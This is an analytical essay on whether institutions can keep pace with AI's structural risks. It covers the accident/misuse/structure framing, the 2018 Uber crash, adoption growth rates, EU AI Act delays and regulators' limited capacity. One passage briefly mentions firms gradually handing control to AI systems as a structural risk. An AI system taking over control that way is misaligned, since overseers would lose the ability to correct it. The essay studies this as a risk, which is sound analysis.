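# Can institutions keep pace with the spread of AI? How well-intentioned actors can still produce catastrophic outcomes

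## What is the argument, and how does it differ from worries about accidents and misuse?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the incentives and environment that shape how people build and use AI, so changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce it. Writers on AI safety contrast it with two more familiar worries, that somebody will use an AI system to do harm and that an AI system will malfunction. They often compare it to climate change. Motorists do not intend to warm the planet, their engines work as designed, and one driver giving up a car makes no measurable difference.

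The argument about institutions builds on this idea. Millions of people and firms use AI, most of them for ordinary purposes. Legislatures, regulators and courts normally correct the side effects of a new technology, and the fear is that this time they will do it too late. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI affects many users and many sectors at once.
2. Each developer, firm or user acts reasonably, given the incentives it faces.
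3. The combined effect damages something they all depend on, such as a market, a public service or trust in what people read.
4. Institutions correct the damage more slowly than it grows.
5. Damage that nobody corrects can become catastrophic.

These are separate claims, and each can fail while the others hold. Diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology into actual use as distinct from its invention, may turn out to be slow, so that the effects stay in a few places where officials can watch them. The actors may be plainly reckless, in which case punishing them would prevent much of the harm. Many small effects can cancel each other out. Institutions may adapt in time. And a system-level outcome (an effect on a whole market, public service or society that no single actor chose) can persist for generations without ruining anyone. For example, cities have never got rid of traffic jams, which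 nobody chooses, but they survive them. It is a separate question whether small harms can add up to an accumulative catastrophe, one with no single decisive event. A reader who accepts everything except that last step has a fairly ordinary argument for better regulation.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If someone gave each premise a hypothetical probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Good evidence for one premise therefore does little to establish the conclusion. Proof that legislatures are slow, for example, would not show that developers behave reasonably or that their combined conduct causes harm. Risk researchers already separate some of these claims. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses a taxonomy that lists competition between developers separately from "governance failure",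 meaning oversight that does not keep pace with AI development.

### Accident, misuse and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse includes forged political videos, automated phishing attacks and drones that carry bombs. By 2019 most discussion of AI risk used only these two categories.

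In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. Remedies then target that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer and offered more places to intervene.

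Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, European armies depended on railways with interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Leaders who mostly wanted to defend themselves but were unsure what their neighbours would do therefore had little time to wait. The trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that it has ever caused a war.

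They then separate two directions of influence. In one, AI changes the incentives that people face. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, requires that a state can still strike back after an attack. If AI helps a rival track submarines and missile launchers that used to be safe, a state that fears for its arsenal has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are defensive. The war that followed might involve no AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They find the same pattern in markets, where AI might favour large firms and produce monopolies, and in privacy, which erodes as data become cheaper to collect and sell.

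Existing incentives also change how people build and deploy AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

A counterfactual test distinguishes the structural view: would changing one actor's behaviour much reduce the risk? Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off. In an invented example, if a hundred skiers cross a slope and each has an independent 2% chance of starting an avalanche, the chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Keeping one skier at home leaves that chance above 86%, but routing the trail over gentler ground, so that each skier's chance falls to 0.1%, reduces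 it to below 10%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) later set a stricter test. It counts a harm as structural if it arises between several people, organisations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's second example fits their argument less well than they thought. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to career and market incentives behind the apparent accident. On their account, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive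 car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Nine months after their article, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its full investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time, and recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber said it had designed the system to do because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's standard emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. These engineering reasons do not rule out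 the commercial pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, but they make it a smaller part of the explanation.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. A change in one person's behaviour would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so the crash by itself does not meet the structural test.

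The test looks different when applied to the level of risk rather than the single event. The NTSB noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Five months before the collision, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the footage from inside the cars. Another driver might well have stopped paying attention too. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

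Even so, a single company, Uber, controlled most of the causes of the Tempe crash. Afterwards it changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, and it phased out the one-second delay. No single developer could fix the weak oversight, however. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, and under federal guidance developers could choose whether to submit a safety report. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. The crash therefore supports the claim that incentives and weak supervision contribute to accidents, but it is weak evidence for harm that no one actor could have prevented.

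### Externalities, collective action and weak institutions

"Externality" is one of economists' older terms for how reasonable conduct can add up to bad outcomes. It means a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, which have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If an AI system makes it easy to fabricate intimate images of someone, the product's price doesn't include the harm to the victim.

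In a collective action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Unlike an externality, which may harm only bystanders, a collective action problem also harms the actors themselves. In the report's example, a developer that delays a model for more testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals, so all developers may test less than they would like. Formal models of such races show when this happens.

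*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical case in which the AI works perfectly. A forecasting model predicts that in five years, maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Growers hold back their stocks because they expect prices to rise. Governments of exporting countries ban exports to protect their own consumers, as some did in 2008. Prices then climb further, and the people who already struggle to afford food suffer most. The forecast is accurate and useful, and the growers and governments each respond in a way that is sensible for them.

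Societies handle such problems through taxes, regulation and liability. These require institutional capacity, meaning the staff, skills, information, legal powers and time that a public body can use to notice a problem and act on it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulators' lack of resources and competence tended to be the biggest practical obstacle to structural remedies within a country. Between states the difficulty is greater because no authority stands above them. An agency can lack capacity even when nothing is changing. The related pacing problem arises when a technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it, which can happen even when agencies are well staffed.

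Systemic risk, a related term from finance, is the risk that a whole system breaks down and not just one of its parts. In the classic example, one bank fails, others react or take losses, and they fail in turn. Systemic risk describes the extent of a breakdown, whereas structural risk describes its cause. For example, a saboteur who blacks out a continent causes a systemic failure through misuse.

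*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares the further meanings that "systemic risk" has in EU law. The AI Act ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives no single definition. It lists four categories of systemic risk, from illegal content to harms to minors, and places duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act's threshold can miss a small model deep inside critical infrastructure but include a huge one that hardly anybody uses. The AI Act's definition is therefore a poor fit for an argument about widespread use, to which the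 small model matters more.

### What "well-intentioned" means

"Well-intentioned" here means only that the harm does not require bad intent; the people involved may still be to blame. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes one comment predicting that competition will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Few people would call such a firm innocent, even though it does not wish to harm anyone.

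In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. He thinks that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah replied that "structural" is more likely to absolve them, because it sounds as if no person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger granted that this was a good point.

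Both worries seem right, and they can be reconciled by separating blame from causation. A comment on another forum post about structural risk borrows a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Incentives can lead people to cause harm in any of these ways except intent. A developer may deserve blame for negligence even though its restraint alone would have changed little. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms first by whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology, and calls the problem "diffusion of responsibility" when no group is.

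### Is structural risk a class of its own?

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk rather than a separate category. On that view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, but not what share of AI risk is structural. They also describe two overlapping groups, AI risks with structural causes and risks outside AI that AI makes worse, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. Clarke later went further in the comments, where he argued that when things go wrong the cause is bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that sorting cases by which of them "mostly" explains the harm adds confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise predicts that most real-world risks will combine several categories.

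Attempts to make the category more systematic support this point. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into those that begin with existing social structures, those that begin with an AI system, and harmful feedback loops between the two. The loops are a real addition, since a race can produce hasty releases that then speed up the race. But Kilian concedes that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and the category excludes very little if it covers one of his examples, the use of AI to design a bioweapon, which almost anyone would call misuse.

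A narrower claim holds up better, which is that some of these risks need neither malice nor incompetence. Several of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples fit it: better surveillance could weaken deterrence, returns to scale could create monopolies, and competent firms could hand over control to AI systems step by step because they could not otherwise compete. In these cases there is no culprit to stop or fault to repair. Critch and Russell sensibly argue that a taxonomy, even one that covers every harm, is useful only if it helps people find new risks or useful interventions. The one-actor test, which asks how much a risk would fall if a single actor reformed, meets that standard if it is treated as a matter of degree. The less the risk would fall, the more the remedy has to come from rules that bind many actors together.

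How many risks fall into the narrower category is an empirical question. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) judged that structural risks from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. That judgement does not cover older uses of AI such as recommendation algorithms. Developers' safety plans may not cover structural risks. The DeepMind researchers left them out of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reasoning that they form a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach, though they expected much of their technical work to be relevant to it.

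## Does AI spread faster than lawmakers can respond?

The fourth premise is that institutions correct damage more slowly than it grows. Whether this is true depends on how quickly people adopt AI and how quickly legislatures, regulators and courts react to its effects. Both speeds are hard to measure, and even researchers who accept the same adoption figures disagree about whether AI is spreading unusually fast.

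### Why law tends to arrive late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time the effects are plain, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

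The pacing problem, a term that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) takes from Marchant and co-authors (2011), concerns only the difference in speed between technology and law. It often appears alongside Collingridge's dilemma, though the two call for different remedies. A parliament that could pass any law within a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody knows what to forbid a week after a technology appears.

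AI policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed to risks in the meantime. A rule can also go out of date while it is in force. The EU AI Act's threshold for powerful models is based on the computing used in training, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time it responds.

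### Where the time goes

Several steps have to happen, roughly in order, before a law changes anything. People have to notice an effect and establish that AI caused it. Officials decide whether to act, a legislature passes a law or an agency writes a rule, and an authority enforces it.

The first task can take years because official statistics were designed for other purposes. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on AI in robots and other machines, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people still pick and pack. Employment statistics record whether a worker has a job, and these workers still have theirs. The change first affects hours, pay or the pace of work, which the statistics mostly miss.

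Establishing what caused a harm is slow even in a simple case. US investigators needed 20 months to publish their full report on the Uber crash in Tempe, which involved one car, one company and a complete record of what the sensors detected. Nobody has a record like that for an effect spread over millions of users. Bengio and colleagues observe that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Enforcement then depends on the responsible authority's staff, powers and data.

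Liu divides the delay into three lags. Observational lag lasts until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu counts a new enforceable duty, a formal regulatory review or a funded programme as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. Distributive lag, which accounts of lawmaking usually leave out, runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected. Speed should also be judged alongside coverage, because an agency may respond promptly to the deployments it can see but see very few of them.

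Liu proposes a way to measure delay but does not measure it. The paper's large-scale data cover conventional industrial robots, and Liu says that robots running on general AI models are still mostly in research, pilot projects or early commercial use. Liu describes the historical cases, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, as illustrations, not predictions.

### How much use grows during the delay

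Delay matters more when a technology spreads quickly. Suppose the number of users doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months. By the time the response arrives, the number of users has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). This growth depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*, so a slow legislature does little harm if the technology also spreads slowly. *L* is the sum of several steps, and the growth factors for those steps multiply. If investigators take one doubling time and legislators take two, the number of users grows by a factor of 2 × 4, or eightfold.

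The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months (8 × ln 2 / ln(22/18)) and grow to about 2.5 times its starting level if lawmakers took three years to respond. These estimates are rough because small rounding differences change them considerably. If both shares are correct only to the nearest whole per cent, the doubling time could be 22 to 37 months, and the three-year growth two to three times.

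Surveys of workers show similar growth rates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of US workers who do at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% in the year to late 2025. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, cites a rise from 20% to 40% in two years in the share of employees who use AI at work. The two surveys differ by nearly a factor of two on how many people use AI, presumably because they asked different questions, but they imply similar growth. ChatGPT has grown much faster, from 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026.

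| Measure of use | Change | Doubling time | Growth in a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in 8 months | 28 months | 2.5 times |
| US workers doing some work with AI | 16% to 21% in 12 months | 31 months | 2.3 times |
| US employees using AI at work | 20% to 40% in 24 months | 24 months | 2.8 times |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 500 million to 1.2 billion in 18 months | 14 months | 5.8 times |

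The figures in the last column are too high because exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. At its recent growth rate, ChatGPT would have 6.9 billion weekly users by September 2029, about four in five people alive. Adoption of new technologies usually follows an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing as fewer people are left to adopt them.

A logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, gives a lower estimate from the same Census figures. If every firm will eventually use AI, the projected share after three years is 47%, compared with 54% on the exponential model. If only half of firms ever will, it is 39%, or 1.8 times the starting share. Nobody knows what share of firms will eventually use AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes research on how AI diffuses as surprisingly underdeveloped, with only a few quantitative models. One of these models adoption like the spread of an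 epidemic, using data from more than 380,000 enterprises in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

Counting users also misses how much they use AI and for what. The count can overstate AI's spread, because a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who relies on it all day, or understate it, because the count doesn't rise when an occasional user becomes a heavy one. Harm also may not grow in proportion to use. The global total hides large differences between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some places, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The model is best used to see how sensitive the outcome is to delay. Cutting the response time from three years to 18 months would reduce ChatGPT's growth before lawmakers respond from 5.8 times to 2.4 times.

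### Seven years of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the first attempt by a major jurisdiction at a comprehensive AI law, provides a real case for *L*. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 32 |
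| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 80 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 88 |

The last two dates in the original text were August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment, as Liu notes. Something that doubled every 28 months would grow about sevenfold in 80 months. That comparison fails for chatbots, because the Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots went from almost no users to hundreds of millions while the Act was still in progress.

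The long timeline is weaker evidence of a pacing problem than its length suggests. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models before they finished the law, and those rules took effect years before the ones for high-risk systems. The EU chose the final postponement after the law had passed, so faster procedures would not have prevented it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe the Commission's proposals to loosen its digital rules as a response to growing geopolitical competition.

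Ojanen and colleagues also asked European specialists what they expected, using a Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires that aims to bring out disagreements among experts as well as consensus. In mid-2024, 29 policymakers, academics and people from think tanks, campaign groups and industry took part. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI development over the next ten years would be too fast for governments to keep up. That is about 18 of the 203 people invited, and only two respondents in that round came from industry. The figure shows that worry about pace is common among people who work on AI policy in Europe, but a forecast doesn't confirm that governments will fall behind.

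In the comments, one respondent pointed out that democratic decisions take time because governments have to consult every group in society, so some of the delay is worthwhile. Another said the claim that regulation lags behind innovation is old and not universally true. In this expert's view, rules such as the EU's data protection law state what society expects, and new technologies have to meet those expectations whenever they arrive. Asked what would keep EU regulation up to date, respondents ranked resources for enforcement first, well above a technology-neutral definition of AI.

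### Does AI spread slowly where mistakes are costly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster than society can adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which also transformed economies but took decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. Invention may be fast, but adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work.

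Narayanan and Kapoor's most relevant evidence comes from decisions that can seriously hurt someone. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as tools for assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a more complex tool that Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. They expect such failures, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, to keep adoption slow wherever the stakes are high.

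Narayanan and Kapoor are just as sceptical of the headline adoption figures. A national survey found that about 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, twice the share that had adopted personal computers after three years. But computers were expensive, while a chatbot can be free. The same study estimated that generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. They conclude that, measured by intensity of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC.

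If they are right, the premise that AI spreads faster than lawmakers can respond is doubtful in the fields where failure would do the most harm. But regulation is one of the things they say slows adoption. Medicine is slow to adopt AI partly because drug and device regulators already existed, and fields without such regulators lack that safeguard.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters and that the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a treatment plan without any of those steps. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical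 decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also objects to measuring adoption by hours of use, since a short session can settle an important decision.

These figures don't show how often the doctors and lawyers used AI or whether anyone came to harm, and a jump of 60 percentage points in one year may partly reflect who answered the survey. I think the distinction between official and informal adoption is the most useful point in the exchange, and it is bad news for regulators. They can require a manufacturer to test a medical device before hospitals buy it, but they have much less control over a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on a private account. The official figures, which show slow adoption, would not reveal that use.

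In a follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. However, an institution's outdated systems slow only its own use of AI, not use by the public it serves.

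In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its technical progress. They give the example of AI companions, whose popularity surprised most observers. Institutions will therefore have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". So even the leading sceptics about speed think that governments face a serious problem in responding to AI, although they expect governments to have more time to solve it.

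Adoption surveys cannot settle the part of the dispute that concerns future systems. In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project said it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which past technologies would be a poor guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the underlying disagreement as whether advanced systems could work out how to fit themselves into organisations, or whether approval procedures, liability and the need to reorganise would hold them back however capable they are. Present data fit both views. Uptake has been unusually quick but barely shows in aggregate economic figures, which could mean that AI is spreading slowly or that firms are still reorganising before the gains arrive. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields. It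 still rejects the word "normal" because AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, but this argument concerns the size of the change, not its pace.

### Does a new technology need a new law?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the general rules of the common law, which judges develop case by case, already cover most of what AI can do. For example, anyone who carelessly injures another person can be liable for negligence, whatever tool they were using. He therefore thinks the delay model is usually wrong to assume that nothing restrains a technology until there is a law about it.

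His historical example is the elevator. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to the new machines, and by 1905 a treatise on elevator law had reached its second edition. Legislatures also passed detailed statutes, some of which aged badly. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that went faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

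Dickinson makes the same case for chatbots that spread falsehoods. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law requires someone to publish the offending words with the necessary degree of fault, but it has never required a human to compose them. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a phone book misprinted a car repair shop's slogan. For self-driving cars, product liability covers vehicle defects and negligence covers careless drivers.

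If general law already applies, the legislative part of *L* shrinks to almost nothing. Dickinson adds that hurrying can make matters worse, because a rule written for today's technology may lock in early designs or favour the large companies that helped to write it. Agencies then hesitate to update the rule because making new ones has become so laborious. The computing threshold in the AI Act gives him some support, because a rule that specific starts to become outdated as soon as it takes effect, and lawmakers have to catch up again.

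General law can also be slow, because a court acts after someone has suffered harm and sued, and it may need several cases to settle how an old principle applies. Dickinson concedes that AI can make fault hard to find. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause might lie in the code, the training data or an unforeseen interaction between subsystems. He thinks courts have several ways to handle such cases, including changing nothing and leaving some victims without compensation. Bengio and colleagues are less confident, calling it uncertain whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread across model developers, the firms that build applications on the models, the organisations that deploy those applications and the users.

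Dickinson's position is strongest when an injured person can identify a particular defendant, as Hood could, and much weaker for the harms at the centre of the structural argument. If thousands of firms each add slightly to the damage while behaving as reasonable firms would, a court may find none of them negligent, however quickly it hears the case.

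## What can regulators see and do today?

When a harm has no clear defendant, dealing with it falls mostly to regulators. Their institutional capacity depends on information, skilled staff, legal powers and speed, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an agency that can ban a product won't do so if nobody has noticed the harm.

### What financial authorities know

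Finance should be one of the easier sectors to monitor, because banks and insurers already report to supervisors in far more detail than most companies. The broadest evidence on what those supervisors know about AI comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge's business school. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 628 organisations: 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities.

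About 120 of the authorities answered a question on what data they collect. Only 24% collected data on how much AI the industry uses, and 43% had no plan to start within two years. Even fewer tracked specific risks.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI the industry uses | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Reliance on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
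| AI-related cyber risks | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Discrimination or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Markets moving together because of AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |

The last row matters most for an argument about combined effects. If many firms' trading models react the same way to the same news, nobody can detect the pattern without comparing firms. Six authorities in the whole sample collected data on this.

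Most authorities would also struggle to work out which firms an OpenAI outage would affect, because fewer than one in five collect data on firms' reliance on AI suppliers. OpenAI was the most widely used supplier of general-purpose models, used by 76% of the financial firms and 48% of the authorities. But 57% of the firms used Google's models, so at least 33% must have used both, and the firms' dependence on OpenAI is less complete than the 76% figure suggests.

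The Centre distributed its voluntary survey through partner organisations and LinkedIn. It acknowledges that institutions with an interest in AI may have been more likely to respond. This self-selection probably inflated the share of authorities that reported collecting data, making authorities look better informed than they are. If those that collect data were twice as likely to respond as the rest, for example, the true share would be about 14%, not 24%. Only two of the 130 authorities operate in North America, so the survey provides almost no information about American supervisors. Some authorities may also have changed their plans since January. Still, the Centre's finding is consistent with that of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The Board concluded in 2026 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI.

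### Why a regulator's own use of AI is a poor guide

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 40% of financial firms had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 20% of authorities. 52% of firms and 28% of authorities were at least piloting AI agents. The Centre sees a possible risk that firms will automate faster than their supervisors acquire the tools to oversee them.

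These figures are weak evidence of how well authorities supervise AI. An authority whose staff draft speeches with a chatbot counts as an adopter even if it knows nothing about the models that banks use to approve loans, while one that uses no AI might still order banks to hand over their test results. Competition also pushes firms to adopt AI quickly, whereas public bodies have stricter purchasing rules and more reason to be careful. Self-selection probably inflates the figures for firms and authorities by different and unknown amounts, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

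An authority's own use of AI matters for some tasks. Nobody can search millions of trades for suspicious patterns by hand, and officials who have worked with a tool are likely to ask better questions about it. The gap between firms and authorities also varies with national income. In advanced economies, 51% of firms and 33% of authorities reported advanced adoption, compared with 32% and 10% in emerging and developing economies. The Centre attributes the low figure for authorities in poorer countries to tight budgets, weak infrastructure and the cost of specialists.

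The authorities' own priorities are better evidence about skills. When asked what AI oversight most needs, 79% of authorities and 44% of firms chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments.

### The EU AI Office: large powers, few staff

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, test models itself, order a company to correct problems and impose fines, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that refuses to provide information or access to a model risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In extreme cases, the Commission can take a model off the EU market.

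Few people are available to use these powers on the most capable models. The AI Office has about 145 staff in total, according to a Commission official cited by the Swedish business site Dagens PS in *EU blir världens AI-polis*. One of its six units, A3, supervises the most advanced models. That unit has 37 officials, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal that draws on Politico's reporting. Dagens PS gives an outside estimate of about 35 and reports that the job will probably take more than 150. The number may be rising, since AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 people as an addition to the Office.

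Hiring is slow, largely because EU pay scales can't match what AI companies offer. Unit A3 also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while it prepared the code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but according to tportal he has not worked directly on AI safety.

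Headcount alone makes the Office look weaker than it is. Few companies build models this capable. If there were ten, 37 officials would be nearly four per company. The companies also have to carry out the basic risk assessments themselves. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, as Verdict reported in *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

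National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most uses of AI by firms that don't build it. The Act gave member states until August 2025 to name these authorities. A year later, Verdict wrote that member states were still "expected" to see that these bodies were properly designated and resourced. The duties for high-risk uses don't begin until December 2027. The EU is therefore better equipped to watch a handful of developers than the thousands of ordinary users whose combined conduct is the main concern of the structural argument.

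### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office first used its powers within weeks of gaining them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. The duty to publish these summaries had applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce it for the first year, and many companies ignored it.

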